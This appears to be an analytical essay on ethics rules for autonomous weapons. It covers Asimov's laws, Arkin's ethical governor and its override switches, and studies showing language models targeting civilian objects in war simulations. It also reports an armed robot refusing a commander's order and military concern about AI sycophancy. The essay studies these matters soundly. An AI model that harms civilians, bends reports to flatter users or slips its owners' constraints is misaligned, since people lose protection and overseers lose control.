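Official Ukrainian claims about autonomy can also go further than the evidence supports. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital transformation minister, announced a "mothership" drone that could find and strike targets autonomously with two smaller drones, but the Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was. CSIS noted in 2025 that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". In December 2024, for example, Ukraine used dozens of ground robots, some with machine guns, and FPV drones to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, but people steered the machines by remote control.

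Soldiers and bloggers can also mistake one kind of drone for another. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia claims Ukraine is using AI drones that lock onto faces*, a Russian blogger claimed that Ukrainian drones had begun homing in on faces, but a Ukrainian channel that analysed footage of the alleged strike thought it might show a drone with a directional charge.

A 2025 CSIS study found that Ukrainian forces left decisions to attack with people, while seeking as much autonomy as would help them for other tasks. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. Jamming makes that fear reasonable, but tracking software and cables have helped both armies resist jamming without letting the drone choose its target.

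### Surrender, wounds and civilian clothes

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, whom lawyers call *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). They still wear their uniforms and may have a rifle beside them. Software that has learned only what an enemy soldier looks like will correctly classify them as enemy soldiers, so a weapon that relies on it will attack them unlawfully.

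To avoid this, the software would have to interpret behaviour. A man in a trench who raises both arms may be surrendering or about to throw a grenade. A man lying still may be badly wounded, or he may be a sniper trying not to be seen. The software may not be able to tell these cases apart from a single picture. It would have to watch what each man does next, but a drone in its final dive has only seconds to do so.

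Training on more footage may not solve the problem, because developers need many labelled examples of whatever they want software to recognise. Surrenders presumably appear in drone footage much less often than trucks, which are common, and they vary more. Soldiers may wave a cloth, drop a weapon, kneel or walk towards the enemy, and an injured soldier may be unable to signal at all.

A soldier who wants to surrender also needs someone to accept the surrender. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up. A drone's pilot may see a soldier's raised hands and turn the drone away, but nobody is watching if the drone has lost its link to the pilot.

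A drone that relies on clothing can mistake fighters for civilians and civilians for fighters, because fighters may wear jeans and civilians in a war zone may wear army jackets for warmth. By law, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, whatever they are wearing. Vehicles can be hard to classify too. Calibre Defence considers it very achievable for the V2U to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because little else looks like them. But both armies also use civilian vehicles to reach the front, and a drone would struggle to identify those as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

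People make these mistakes too, as in the Kabul strike of 2021. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, reported in 2013 that supporters of autonomous weapons wanted to judge them against the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard". That is a fair test, but we can't tell from a drone's success rate against trucks whether it would pass. The test would have to include wounded and surrendering soldiers, and compare the software's decisions with those of pilots who saw the same pictures.

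An army can avoid some of these errors by letting its drones attack only tanks, guns and radars. This would protect the man with raised hands in the trench, but it would do less to protect a tank crew trying to surrender, because the software would still recognise their tank as a target.

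## Asimov's three laws applied to an armed robot

A robot that followed Asimov's first law would never attack anybody, including wounded or surrendering soldiers. Suppose an army built the three laws into an armed drone anyway, and the drone understood the laws and its surroundings perfectly. The drone is circling a valley where an enemy soldier is setting up a mortar within range of a village, and an officer orders it to kill the soldier.

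### The first law and attempts to repair it

Under Asimov's laws, a drone ordered to attack an enemy soldier has to refuse, because the first law forbids it to injure a human being and takes priority over any order. The law of armed conflict would allow the attack, since the soldier is a combatant.

The law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm by doing nothing. If a jet from the drone's own side is about to bomb the mortar, the drone must try to save the enemy soldier, perhaps by warning him. It must also try to save the villagers. If the soldier is ready to fire and the drone can stop him only with its missile, it breaks the law whether it shoots or waits. The philosopher Tom Sorell discusses a similar case in Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to* (2017) and concludes that a drone killing attackers to save its own side's citizens both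 follows and breaks the first law.

Asimov considered dropping the inaction clause. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, describes how a robot could then start an automatic firing sequence and let it continue after a civilian wandered into the line of fire. The shortened law would still stop the drone from shooting the soldier, but it would no longer require the drone to help the village.

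Another of Asimov's versions covers only harm that the robot knows it will cause. Lin and colleagues point out that a criminal could get round this by having one robot place dynamite, another attach a cord and a third light it. Military machines could also divide an attack, with one drone reporting a position and another bombing the coordinates. The V-1 could not have broken this version, because it could not detect people.

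An army could also change the meaning of "human". Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, recalls an Asimov story in which robots recognise only one group of people as human, and commit genocide while following the laws. The National Interest's *The Third Offset Must Update Asimov's Laws of Robotics* predicts that armed forces will replace "human" with "friend". That would let the drone attack the soldier and oblige it to protect its own side's troops. But the villagers are neither friends nor enemies, so the new rule would leave out the people the principle of distinction exists to protect. It would also depend on the drone recognising its friends, which a Patriot battery failed to do when it shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

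Asimov later added a "zeroth law", which ranks above the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let humanity come to harm. This law could justify killing one person to save everyone. But a single mortar doesn't threaten humanity, so the drone would still have to hold its fire.

### Orders from anyone

The second law requires a robot to obey human beings, without specifying which ones. Suppose the mortar has gone, the drone is only watching an empty road, and an enemy soldier radios it to fly home. Flying home injures nobody, so the drone has to obey. If its own officer then orders it back to the road, it has two contradictory orders of equal rank.

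Asimov's second law would make an armed robot obey enemies as well as its owner. Singer asks whether he would really want Osama bin Laden to be able to order his robot about. Armies put a lot of effort into preventing enemies from controlling their weapons. In *Meet A.I. Joe*, Arquilla mentions Iran's claim that it hacked an American drone in 2011 and landed it safely on Iranian territory. If the drone had followed the second law, Iran could have ordered it to land without hacking it.

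### Self-protection and "Runaround"

Singer also objects to the third law, which requires a robot to protect itself. Armies often want robots for missions in which the robots may be destroyed. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at UCLA, makes the same point in a Reuters story by Baptista, saying that a robot "can become expendable" if losing it saves a human life.

This conflict is only partial, because the third law ranks below the second. A character in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942) explains that danger pushes a robot to turn back, but a direct order normally pushes it more strongly to go on. So the drone would fly into anti-aircraft fire to photograph a bridge if an officer firmly told it to. A Carnegie Mellon roboticist quoted in the University of Memphis's *The 3 Laws of Robotics* compares the robot to a private who is supposed to go to their death on an officer's command.

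In "Runaround", the expensive robot Speedy ends up circling a selenium pool because its third law has been strengthened and the order it must obey was only casual. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose the order pushes Speedy forward with a strength of 5, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 10 divided by its distance from the pool in kilometres. The two are equal at 2 km, so Speedy circles there. An order four times as strong would bring it to within 500 metres. A costly reconnaissance drone built like this might circle just outside camera range of an air-defence site until it ran out of fuel.

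The two men in the story first try to drive Speedy back by having jars of oxalic acid thrown behind it. The acid gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, which increases the danger. Speedy retreats, then returns as the gas clears, because the men have only moved the point of balance. When one of them, Powell, walks into the lethal sunlight to trigger the first law, an older robot also comes to help. Powell orders it to stay away, but it keeps coming. A military drone that behaved this way would abandon its mission to help anyone in danger, on either side, and would ignore orders to come back.

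Asimov built his plots around the laws' failures, so the laws are a poor precedent for anyone who thinks that three clear rules in the right order would keep a robot safe.

### Two objections that need separate answers

Singer's most important objection is that an army arms a Reaper in order to harm people. "That is the very point!" he writes. The army also wants a robot that obeys only authorized people and doesn't try to avoid being destroyed, so its requirements conflict with all three laws.

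Singer also reports a different objection from roboticists. Rodney Brooks of iRobot, which made the PackBot military robot and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said he couldn't build the laws into the company's machines. Daniel Wilson, another roboticist, complained that the laws are in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?" The engineers Murphy and Woods (2009) added in *Beyond Asimov*, their critique of the laws, that robots could not infallibly recognise people, work out what they intended or interpret a scene in context.

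Wilson's complaint is now largely out of date. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) both set out Asimov's laws in ordinary English as a "constitution" for robots. A language model can take an English sentence as an instruction, so nobody has to translate the laws into code. But the model may still apply them incorrectly. To obey the first law in a real valley, it would have to detect a shepherd behind a wall and predict where a missile's fragments would go.

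None of this progress helps with Singer's objection. The imaginary drone understood everything perfectly, and it refused to fire. An engineer who overcame every difficulty Brooks had in mind would have built a machine that no army could use as a weapon. The technical objection applies just as much to a robot that cares for elderly people, even though nobody wants that robot to harm anyone.

### The Navy report on rule-based ethics

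In their 2008 report, funded by the Office of Naval Research, Lin and colleagues examined several ways to program a robot to behave ethically. One way, which they call "top-down", is to turn a moral theory into an algorithm. Asimov's laws are an example, because they treat morality as a set of duties to carry out.

Other writers had tried to improve the laws by adding to them. Lyuben Dilov required a robot to make clear that it is a robot. Roger Clarke drew up a set of seven laws, including a ban on helping to build any robot not subject to them. But a longer list doesn't help a robot recognize when a rule applies. Lin and colleagues give the example of a medic holding a knife over a fallen fighter. A robot that knows only that knives injure people might try to stop the medic from operating. Even if engineers could fix all such faults, Lin and colleagues conclude, Asimov's laws would remain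 "simply inapplicable to the military context", because armies will probably ask autonomous robots to kill.

The report also finds problems with the main alternatives. A robot could calculate the consequences of every available action and pick the best action, but it can't foresee every consequence and might not finish calculating in time. It could instead learn from experience, as a child does, but then it would have no rule to fall back on in an unfamiliar situation, and its learned patterns wouldn't explain why it acted as it did.

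Lin and colleagues prefer to combine fixed rules with learning, and would have owners use the robot only in situations it can handle. For a military robot, the rules would be the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement for each mission. These would serve as a "proxy for a full-fledged morality". Ronald Arkin, a roboticist they cite, was already working on a program to check a robot's use of force against such rules.

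Under such rules, the drone could attack the soldier with the mortar but would have to spare the villagers, which is what most armies say they want. Arquilla, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, likewise thought robots should at least have to follow the law of armed conflict, as soldiers do.

Three writers in the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily said that military humanoid robots "clearly violate" Asimov's first law, according to Dang in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*. They wanted to replace Asimov's principles with a requirement that robots be subordinate to humans, respect them and protect them, according to Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots*. Robots would also have to be able to limit their use of force and stop an attack when necessary.

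The Navy report is inconsistent about how far the law of armed conflict would help a programmer. Lin and colleagues recommend it because the law and the rules of engagement "make clear what actions are legal and illegal". Later they say the same rules are much more complex than Asimov's laws and leave plenty of room for vague or contradictory commands. They ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will die too. To decide, the robot may need a specific number of acceptable civilian deaths, which nobody has set.

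The later passage is right about proportionality. If three villagers are standing near the mortar, the drone can't look up whether three is too many to put at risk. The earlier passage fits simpler rules better, such as an order not to fire into a marked area around a hospital.

John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center proposed a rule closer to Asimov's, under which robots would target weapons and not the people holding them. This might work if soldiers had a warning and enough time to move away, but otherwise a missile that destroys a mortar will usually kill whoever is loading it. The robot would also have to recognise weapons, and Noel Sharkey raised the possibility of a child pointing an ice cream cone at a patrol robot, which might mistake it for a weapon.

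Lin and colleagues ask only that a robot behave better than soldiers do, and they think this may be a low bar. In a US Army survey from 2006, about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating a non-combatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot feels no anger or fear, which is a good reason to expect fewer crimes of revenge. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer mistakes, because people also make them when they aren't enraged, as the crew who watched the car in Kabul in 2021 did.

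### Rules for the people who deploy robots

Murphy and Woods think Asimov's biggest mistake was making the robot responsible for safety. Legally, a robot is a product, so after an accident people look for whoever built it badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. The two engineers therefore wrote their own three laws.

| Subject | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The robot must not injure people or let them come to harm | People must not deploy a robot unless it and its operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics |
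| Orders | The robot must obey people | The robot must respond to people as their roles require |
| Self-protection | The robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the other laws | The robot must be able to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and respects the other two laws |

Under the new second law, the drone can ignore the enemy soldier on the radio because he has no role that entitles him to give it orders. The new third law allows for expendable machines, but Murphy and Woods think that many robots protect themselves too little. They compare a remotely controlled robot to an astronaut who must wait for mission control's permission to duck. Engineers have known since the 1960s how to make a robot refuse a move that would cause a collision, unless the operator insists, but the extra sensors cost money.

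Murphy and Woods's first law would have been more useful than Asimov's in some of the real cases. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked most of its communications equipment and some identification codes. A rule against deploying it in that condition might have helped, but a rule in the computer against harming humans would not have, because the computer misclassified the aircraft as a missile. Murphy and Woods also want robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's "black box". A recorder that survived the explosion could have shown whether anyone was controlling the Kargu-2 drones in Libya.

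This law's standard is weak because it doesn't specify who decides what the highest ethics require of a weapon, so an army could sincerely believe that it already complies. The standard would allow the strike on the mortar if the army had tested the drone, trained the crew and acted legally.

*Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) also puts the duty on people but keeps the ban on harm. It proposes that nobody may build or use a robot that violates the first law, and suggests the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, as a model. Nobody would need to teach the robot anything. But the ban would cover the remotely piloted Reaper as well as drones that choose their own targets, and governments that rely on such weapons would be unlikely to sign.

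### Does military funding work against harm-avoiding rules?

The Canadian science-fiction writer Sawyer (1991) argued in *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* that there would probably never be a general law against harming humans, because the military pays for "a huge amount" of research on AI and robotics and wants ways to harm the other side. He returned to the idea in *Robot Ethics* (2007), an editorial in *Science*. South Korea, Japan and a European research network were drafting ethical guidelines for robots, but the United States was not. Sawyer suggested that this might be because many American robots were made for the military and designed to harm people. Singer wrote in 2009 that the military provided much of the funding for robotics and was paying for "the very opposite of Asimov's laws".

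None of these pieces gives a figure for military funding or compares military research with civilian research, but there is evidence of pressure to build unmanned vehicles. Lin and colleagues cite targets Congress set for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. They feared the deadlines would encourage a "rush to market".

However, the military can meet a target for unmanned vehicles with robots that don't kill, and it has paid for many that fit the first law quite well. By 2007, the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and they had neutralised 10,000 improvised bombs, according to news reports cited by Lin and colleagues. It had sent three SWORDS robots armed with machine guns to Iraq. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also paid for software that drives vehicles off-road without GPS.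 That project finished its tests by January 2026, and the software is also available to commercial users, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026).

Robots built for homes and factories don't follow anything like the three laws either, which suggests that military funding isn't the main obstacle. Brooks gave a technical reason that applied to the company's robots generally. Sawyer's explanation was that businesses resist safeguards imposed by outsiders, which would be true whether or not they had an army as a customer.

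The military has also paid for research on rules. Besides the Navy report, the US Army Research Laboratory sponsored the work behind Woods's part of *Beyond Asimov*. In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, to develop ways of measuring whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. One went to the University of New South Wales, which is working with ethics researchers in the United States, according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

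Military funders do take an interest in ethical rules, but the rules they pay for are compatible with killing. Lin and colleagues state that they don't want to hold back research on autonomous military robots, and Murphy and Woods leave out Asimov's ban on harming humans. Truthout's *The Three Laws of Pentagon Robotics* accuses the philosophers who work on such projects of applying a "varnish" of morality. But these researchers had their own reasons for rejecting Asimov's laws, and the funding doesn't show that they would have written anything different without it.

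Armies also have selfish reasons to want safety constraints. In October 2007 a robotic cannon, which Lin and colleagues call semi-autonomous, malfunctioned in South Africa, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. American officers kept SWORDS behind sandbags because they did not trust it. The Pentagon's AI principles include "reliable" and "governable" (Keller, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*). China's military newspaper has warned about AI that alters facts to suit its users' biases (Liu, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). Such software may lead commanders into bad decisions.

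These reasons favour machines that do what their owners intend, and DARPA's *ASIMOV* page calls "adherence to the commander's intent" a key part of the programme. Civilians benefit from this when the commander intends to spare them. The people who launched V-1s at London did not intend to spare civilians, and a more accurate V-1 would have hit the crowded centre more often.

Lin and colleagues describe a case where obedience and the protection of civilians conflict. A commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are known to hide. The robot senses through the walls that many children are inside and refuses, because it has been instructed to minimise civilian casualties. They consider it a moral improvement if robots refuse unlawful orders, but they leave open whether the officer or the robot should prevail here, and who would be responsible for the result. An officer who hadn't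 known about the children might be grateful for the refusal, but one who knew and still wanted the attack would ask for the rule to be removed from the software.

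## Arkin's program for checking a robot's use of force

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put rules of this kind into software for armed robots and had to decide who could switch the rules off. His "ethical governor" is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it blocks the attack if a stored rule forbids it. The rules come from the law of armed conflict and each mission's rules of engagement.

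Arkin proposed the project to the US Army in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. He told the magazine that it was "a hard sell".

### The case for robots over soldiers

Arkin expects a robot to break the laws of war less often than people do, though not to behave perfectly in battle. He makes this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, and much of his evidence about people comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq.

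| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Of the two groups combined, 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Just under 10 per cent said their unit changed the rules of engagement to get the job done.

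The 10 per cent or so who admitted mistreating non-combatants had hit or kicked someone, or damaged property, unnecessarily. That figure leaves out killing, so we can't compare it with the rate at which a drone attacks the wrong people. Most of the other answers were about attitudes. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. Because the study counted witnesses and killers together, we can't use it to work out how many men killed anyone unlawfully.

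The link with anger is more useful to Arkin's argument. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, and troops who had lost a team member also committed more violations. A robot feels neither anger nor grief. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people, to combine information faster, and to report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

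Arkin adds that robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", which resembles confirmation bias and may have contributed to the Vincennes shooting down flight 655. The ship's computer correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, which the crew got wrong. But in 2003 a Patriot computer misclassified a British jet as a missile. Removing human errors doesn't make a robot safer if it makes enough errors of its own, and Arkin has no error rate for robots to compare with the survey results.

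### The conditions for firing

The governor's rules divide the lethal actions available to the robot into ethical and unethical ones. The robot may take any non-lethal action and any ethical lethal one. If it proposes an unethical lethal action, the governor blocks the attack. Sending a target's position to a bomber isn't a lethal action by the robot, so the governor would apparently allow it without a check.

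Each rule is a short record in a database. The record states whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, what it means in plain English and whether it is switched on. It also contains a logical statement that the program can test. For one prohibition, the statement is "the robot has identified the target AND the target is near a cultural landmark". If both halves are true, the robot may not fire. The program keeps rules from the laws of war in long-term memory and the current mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory.

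The checks begin only if somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and if there is a military need. The robot may then fire if it meets four conditions:

1. λ ≥ τ, where λ is the software's certainty about what the target is, and τ is the minimum certainty that people set before the mission.
2. Every active prohibition is false.
3. At least one active obligation is true.
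4. Some available weapon, released from some position, would keep the expected civilian harm within the limit for that target.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.95 and the robot is 90 per cent certain that a man on a roof is an enemy fighter. It fails the first condition and can't fire, but it may move closer to get a better look. If its certainty then rises to 97 per cent and no prohibition applies, it still can't fire unless an order requires attacks on targets of that kind. A soldier who has permission to shoot can decide whether to do so, but this robot shoots only if its rules also require it.

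The program also has a branch for soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. It changes their status to non-combatant and alerts friendly forces to take them prisoner. The program reaches that branch only if the robot's sensors recognise the surrender or wound.

### Enemy soldiers at a funeral

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab, on a drone looking for enemy troops and vehicles. The drone was allowed to attack only inside two "kill zones". The team set the drone's basic software to fire at any enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop an attack.

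In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the first kill zone. Its basic software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal against the rules.

| Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the drone identified the target with enough certainty? | A group of enemy soldiers | Yes, continue |
| Is the target outside the mission area? | Inside the first kill zone | Prohibition false |
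| Would the attack hit a hospital? | The hospital is in the second kill zone | Prohibition false |
| Is the target near a cultural landmark? | The program counts the cemetery as one | Prohibition true, block the attack |
| Does an order require the attack? | The program doesn't get this far | None |
| Would it harm too many civilians? | The program doesn't get this far | None |

The drone goes back to its mission, and the governor reports which rule blocked the attack so that a commander or the drone's planning software can choose another action.

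This rule protects a place, so it would not apply if the same funeral were held in an open field. Any civilian mourners there would depend on the program's later estimate of harm for protection. If the soldiers left the cemetery along a road in the kill zone, the prohibition would stop applying once they were far enough away, because the program repeats its checks every time the robot proposes an attack.

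A programmer also had to interpret the law to write the rule. The rule's plain-English description forbids attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings and historic monuments, but its logical statement is broader and forbids attacks on any target near such property. Someone had to decide that a cemetery counts as cultural property, and how many metres count as near. Those decisions made the robot more cautious than the description requires, but a programmer could as easily write a rule that is too narrow.

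### Estimating civilian harm

If a target passes the first three conditions, the program looks for a way to attack it with limited harm to civilians. For this it needs the strength of each weapon and a limit on harm. Arkin's team made up both sets of figures. These are their figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, with the distances converted to metres:

| Weapon | Chance of success | Danger to combatants | Danger to civilians | Damage to buildings |
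|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | within 0.15 m | within 0.3 m | within 0.15 m |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | within 3 m | within 6 m | within 3 m |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | within 305 m | within 610 m | within 152 m |

The limit on civilian harm depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. The program permits no civilian harm at level 1, low harm at level 2, medium harm at levels 3 and 4, and high harm at level 5.

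The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition, then picks the one with the least expected harm (named "carnage" in the code) from the rest. If that harm is above the limit, the program tries the next weapon. If no weapon is left, it blocks the attack.

In a second scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. An order requires attacks on enemy convoys. The program first tests the GBU-12 and discards release positions that would damage the hospital. It then finds a position that would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. The program's rules allow that much harm for a target of this importance, so the governor lets the drone drop the bomb.

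The search stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, without checking whether a weaker one would have spared the taxi. The imaginary drone carried four Hellfires, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. If their chances were independent, firing all four would succeed about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴) and endanger civilians only within 6 metres of each explosion. A commander who took the duty of precaution seriously might prefer that to a 90 per cent chance of success that involved killing the taxi driver. The program doesn't make this comparison, though a programmer could add it.

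### What the simulations tested

Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists the scenarios, several working prototypes and videos of them in MissionLab, but describes no trial on a real aircraft. The simulator gave the governor facts such as "this target is a group of enemy soldiers" and "this is a hospital", and the governor applied its rules to them correctly. This was a fair test of the logic, but it didn't test whether a robot would get those facts right, or whether it would do better than soldiers in the same situation, which was Arkin's reason for building the governor.

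Arkin called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision". He has also written, under a DARPA contract, about the legal requirements for autonomous weapons.

### Telling fighters from civilians

In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman disputed the governor's starting assumption. They wrote that cameras, lasers and heat sensors may detect a human being but "cannot tell us much else". They also doubted that better sensors would be enough, because no legal definition of a civilian is precise enough to program. Additional Protocol I defines civilians mainly as people who aren't combatants, and the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense.

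Arkin thinks technology will eventually make accurate identification possible, though he lists it among the "daunting problems remaining". Until then, he argues, the certainty threshold should keep a robot from firing when its identification of a target is too uncertain.

The threshold works only if the certainty figure is accurate. Suppose the software rates each of 100 people in a town as 97 per cent likely to be a fighter, but only 80 of them are. With τ at 0.95, all 100 meet the first condition, including 20 civilians. The governor can't detect the mistake, because it uses the 97 per cent figure without checking it. Raising τ to 0.99 would stop the robot from attacking any of them, but an army might not want a robot that fires so rarely.

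Arkin's two arguments are also in tension. A robot can identify a warship or a column of tanks much more easily than a fighter in ordinary clothes. But his figures on misconduct come from Iraq, where troops lived among civilians and the enemy often wore no uniform, and he names the lack of a clearly defined enemy as one cause of war crimes. The places where soldiers most need a check on their behaviour are therefore among those where a robot would be least able to provide one. A governor could still be worth having on a drone that attacks only tanks, since it would block an attack on a tank parked beside a marked hospital, but the argument about angry soldiers gives little support to that use.

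### Can a program weigh civilian lives?

Sharkey and Suchman divide proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to minimise civilian harm once somebody has decided to attack, by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well. The hard problem is whether to attack at all, given the likely deaths and military gain. An attack might destroy a convoy but also turn a district against the army that launched it. Sharkey and Suchman want a human commander to make that judgement and take responsibility for it.

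The governor handles the easy problem, though with the flaw that left the taxi in danger. People handled the hard one beforehand, when they rated the convoy at level 2 and decided that level 2 justifies low harm. The program looks up those decisions to check whether the harm is too great for the target, and sometimes refuses permission as a result.

I think the table could still be useful, because commanders often have to set limits before an operation, and a program might apply them more consistently than tired officers do. But the military gain can change after somebody has entered the rating. If the convoy's crews abandon their vehicles and the front line moves 50 kilometres away, destroying the convoy may gain the army almost nothing, yet the table would allow the same risk to the taxi until somebody changed the rating.

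The rules of engagement raise a similar problem. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Sharkey and Suchman cite, points out that these rules reflect political and strategic concerns as well as law, and often seem vague to soldiers on the ground. A soldier can ask what a vague order means, but a programmer has to choose one meaning, perhaps months before the mission.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a drone with a governor bombs a wedding party. The officer who launched it says the software had passed every test. The programmer says the officer chose the area. The technician who set the certainty threshold says headquarters supplied the number. Punishing the drone would achieve nothing. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one can resolve such uncertainty about responsibility, and that using these weapons is therefore unethical.

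Arkin tried to establish who is responsible for a robot's actions before it leaves on a mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes his team's prototype program, which advises operators about their responsibility for the mission. Together with the requirement that somebody accept responsibility before the robot may fire, this program should at least let investigators identify that person.

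It helps to have the name of someone responsible. After the reports of autonomous Kargu-2 attacks in Libya, outsiders couldn't even establish whether the drones had operators. But Sparrow's objection is also about fairness. An officer who accepts responsibility for a robot without being able to predict its mistakes is in much the same position as the guard who approves every shot without looking. Sharkey and Suchman report another reply, by the legal scholars Anderson and Waxman, who regard trials as only one of many ways to make armies obey the law. That's true, but even without a trial, an army needs to know who made a mistake in order to correct it.

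Arkin asked roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public who was to blame for a robot's errors. They blamed robots least, but 40 per cent still held an autonomous robot responsible to a significant or very significant extent. The typical respondent was a young, highly educated man who liked robots, so the figure may not hold for the wider public. It still suggests that people can easily blame a machine that nobody can punish, which would benefit whoever deployed it.

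Arkin also proposed that the robot respond to mistakes by keeping a number called "guilt", which rises each time somebody reports an ethical violation. Once the number passes a fixed maximum, no lethal action counts as ethical and the robot stops firing. If the maximum is 10 and every violation adds 4, the robot can still fire after two violations but not after three.

Sharkey and Suchman compare this mechanism to a thermostat and suggest that "weapons disabler" would be a more accurate name. They worry that politicians who hear of robots with guilt and compassion will believe that engineers have nearly solved the problem of war crimes. Taking a robot out of action after repeated errors is sensible, whatever the mechanism is called. But it depends on people noticing and reporting the errors, and many of the troops in the Army's survey wouldn't promise to report a comrade.

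### The owner's settings

Each rule in the governor has an on/off switch, which operators can use to override it. The rules taken from the laws of war are better protected because changing them requires two keys, although both keys would presumably belong to the same army.

An army could also get most of what it wanted without changing those rules. If a commander raises the importance of the convoy beside the apartment building from 2 to 5, the program will accept high civilian harm. The commander can also lower τ so that the drone attacks people identified with less certainty, or extend the kill zone. Somebody could leave the cemetery off the map. In each case the governor would still work as designed, but it would permit attacks it had previously blocked.

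If a robot's owner can override its governor, the governor constrains the robot only as far as the owner wishes. An air force that wanted to terrorise a city, as the Luftwaffe did in 1944, could enter the whole city as a kill zone and give it the highest importance, or leave the governor out of the robot.

Still, the people who break the rules are often not the people who set them. Nearly one in ten of the troops in Iraq said that their unit modified the rules of engagement, presumably without the generals' approval. If only headquarters could change a robot's rules, an angry sergeant couldn't change them after losing a friend. An army that wants to obey the law could use a governor to enforce its policy on its units, and a record of every changed setting would make cheating riskier for officers.

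In Arkin's survey, 59 per cent of respondents would let an autonomous robot refuse orders it judged unethical, and 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Americans were less willing than others to allow refusals. Policymakers and respondents with military experience, the groups closest to buying such robots, were more likely than the public or the roboticists to want the same standards for robots and soldiers.

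### Language models as military planners

Arkin's team had to translate each rule into logic by hand, a step that isn't needed with large language models. Armed forces are considering using these models for planning and advising commanders, so researchers have begun to test how well the models apply the law of armed conflict.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 through 90 simulated crises in three regions of the world. Each simulation lasted several turns and involved several AI agents. Drinkall measured how often the models targeted civilian objects and "dual-use" objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, as well as the average and maximum number of civilian casualties the models accepted.

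All three models targeted civilian objects, and they broke the principle of distinction at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. If the rate counts simulations with at least one such target, that means between 5 and 20 of every 30. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. *WARBENCH* (2026), another set of military scenarios for commercial models, tests for gaps in how they handle international law.

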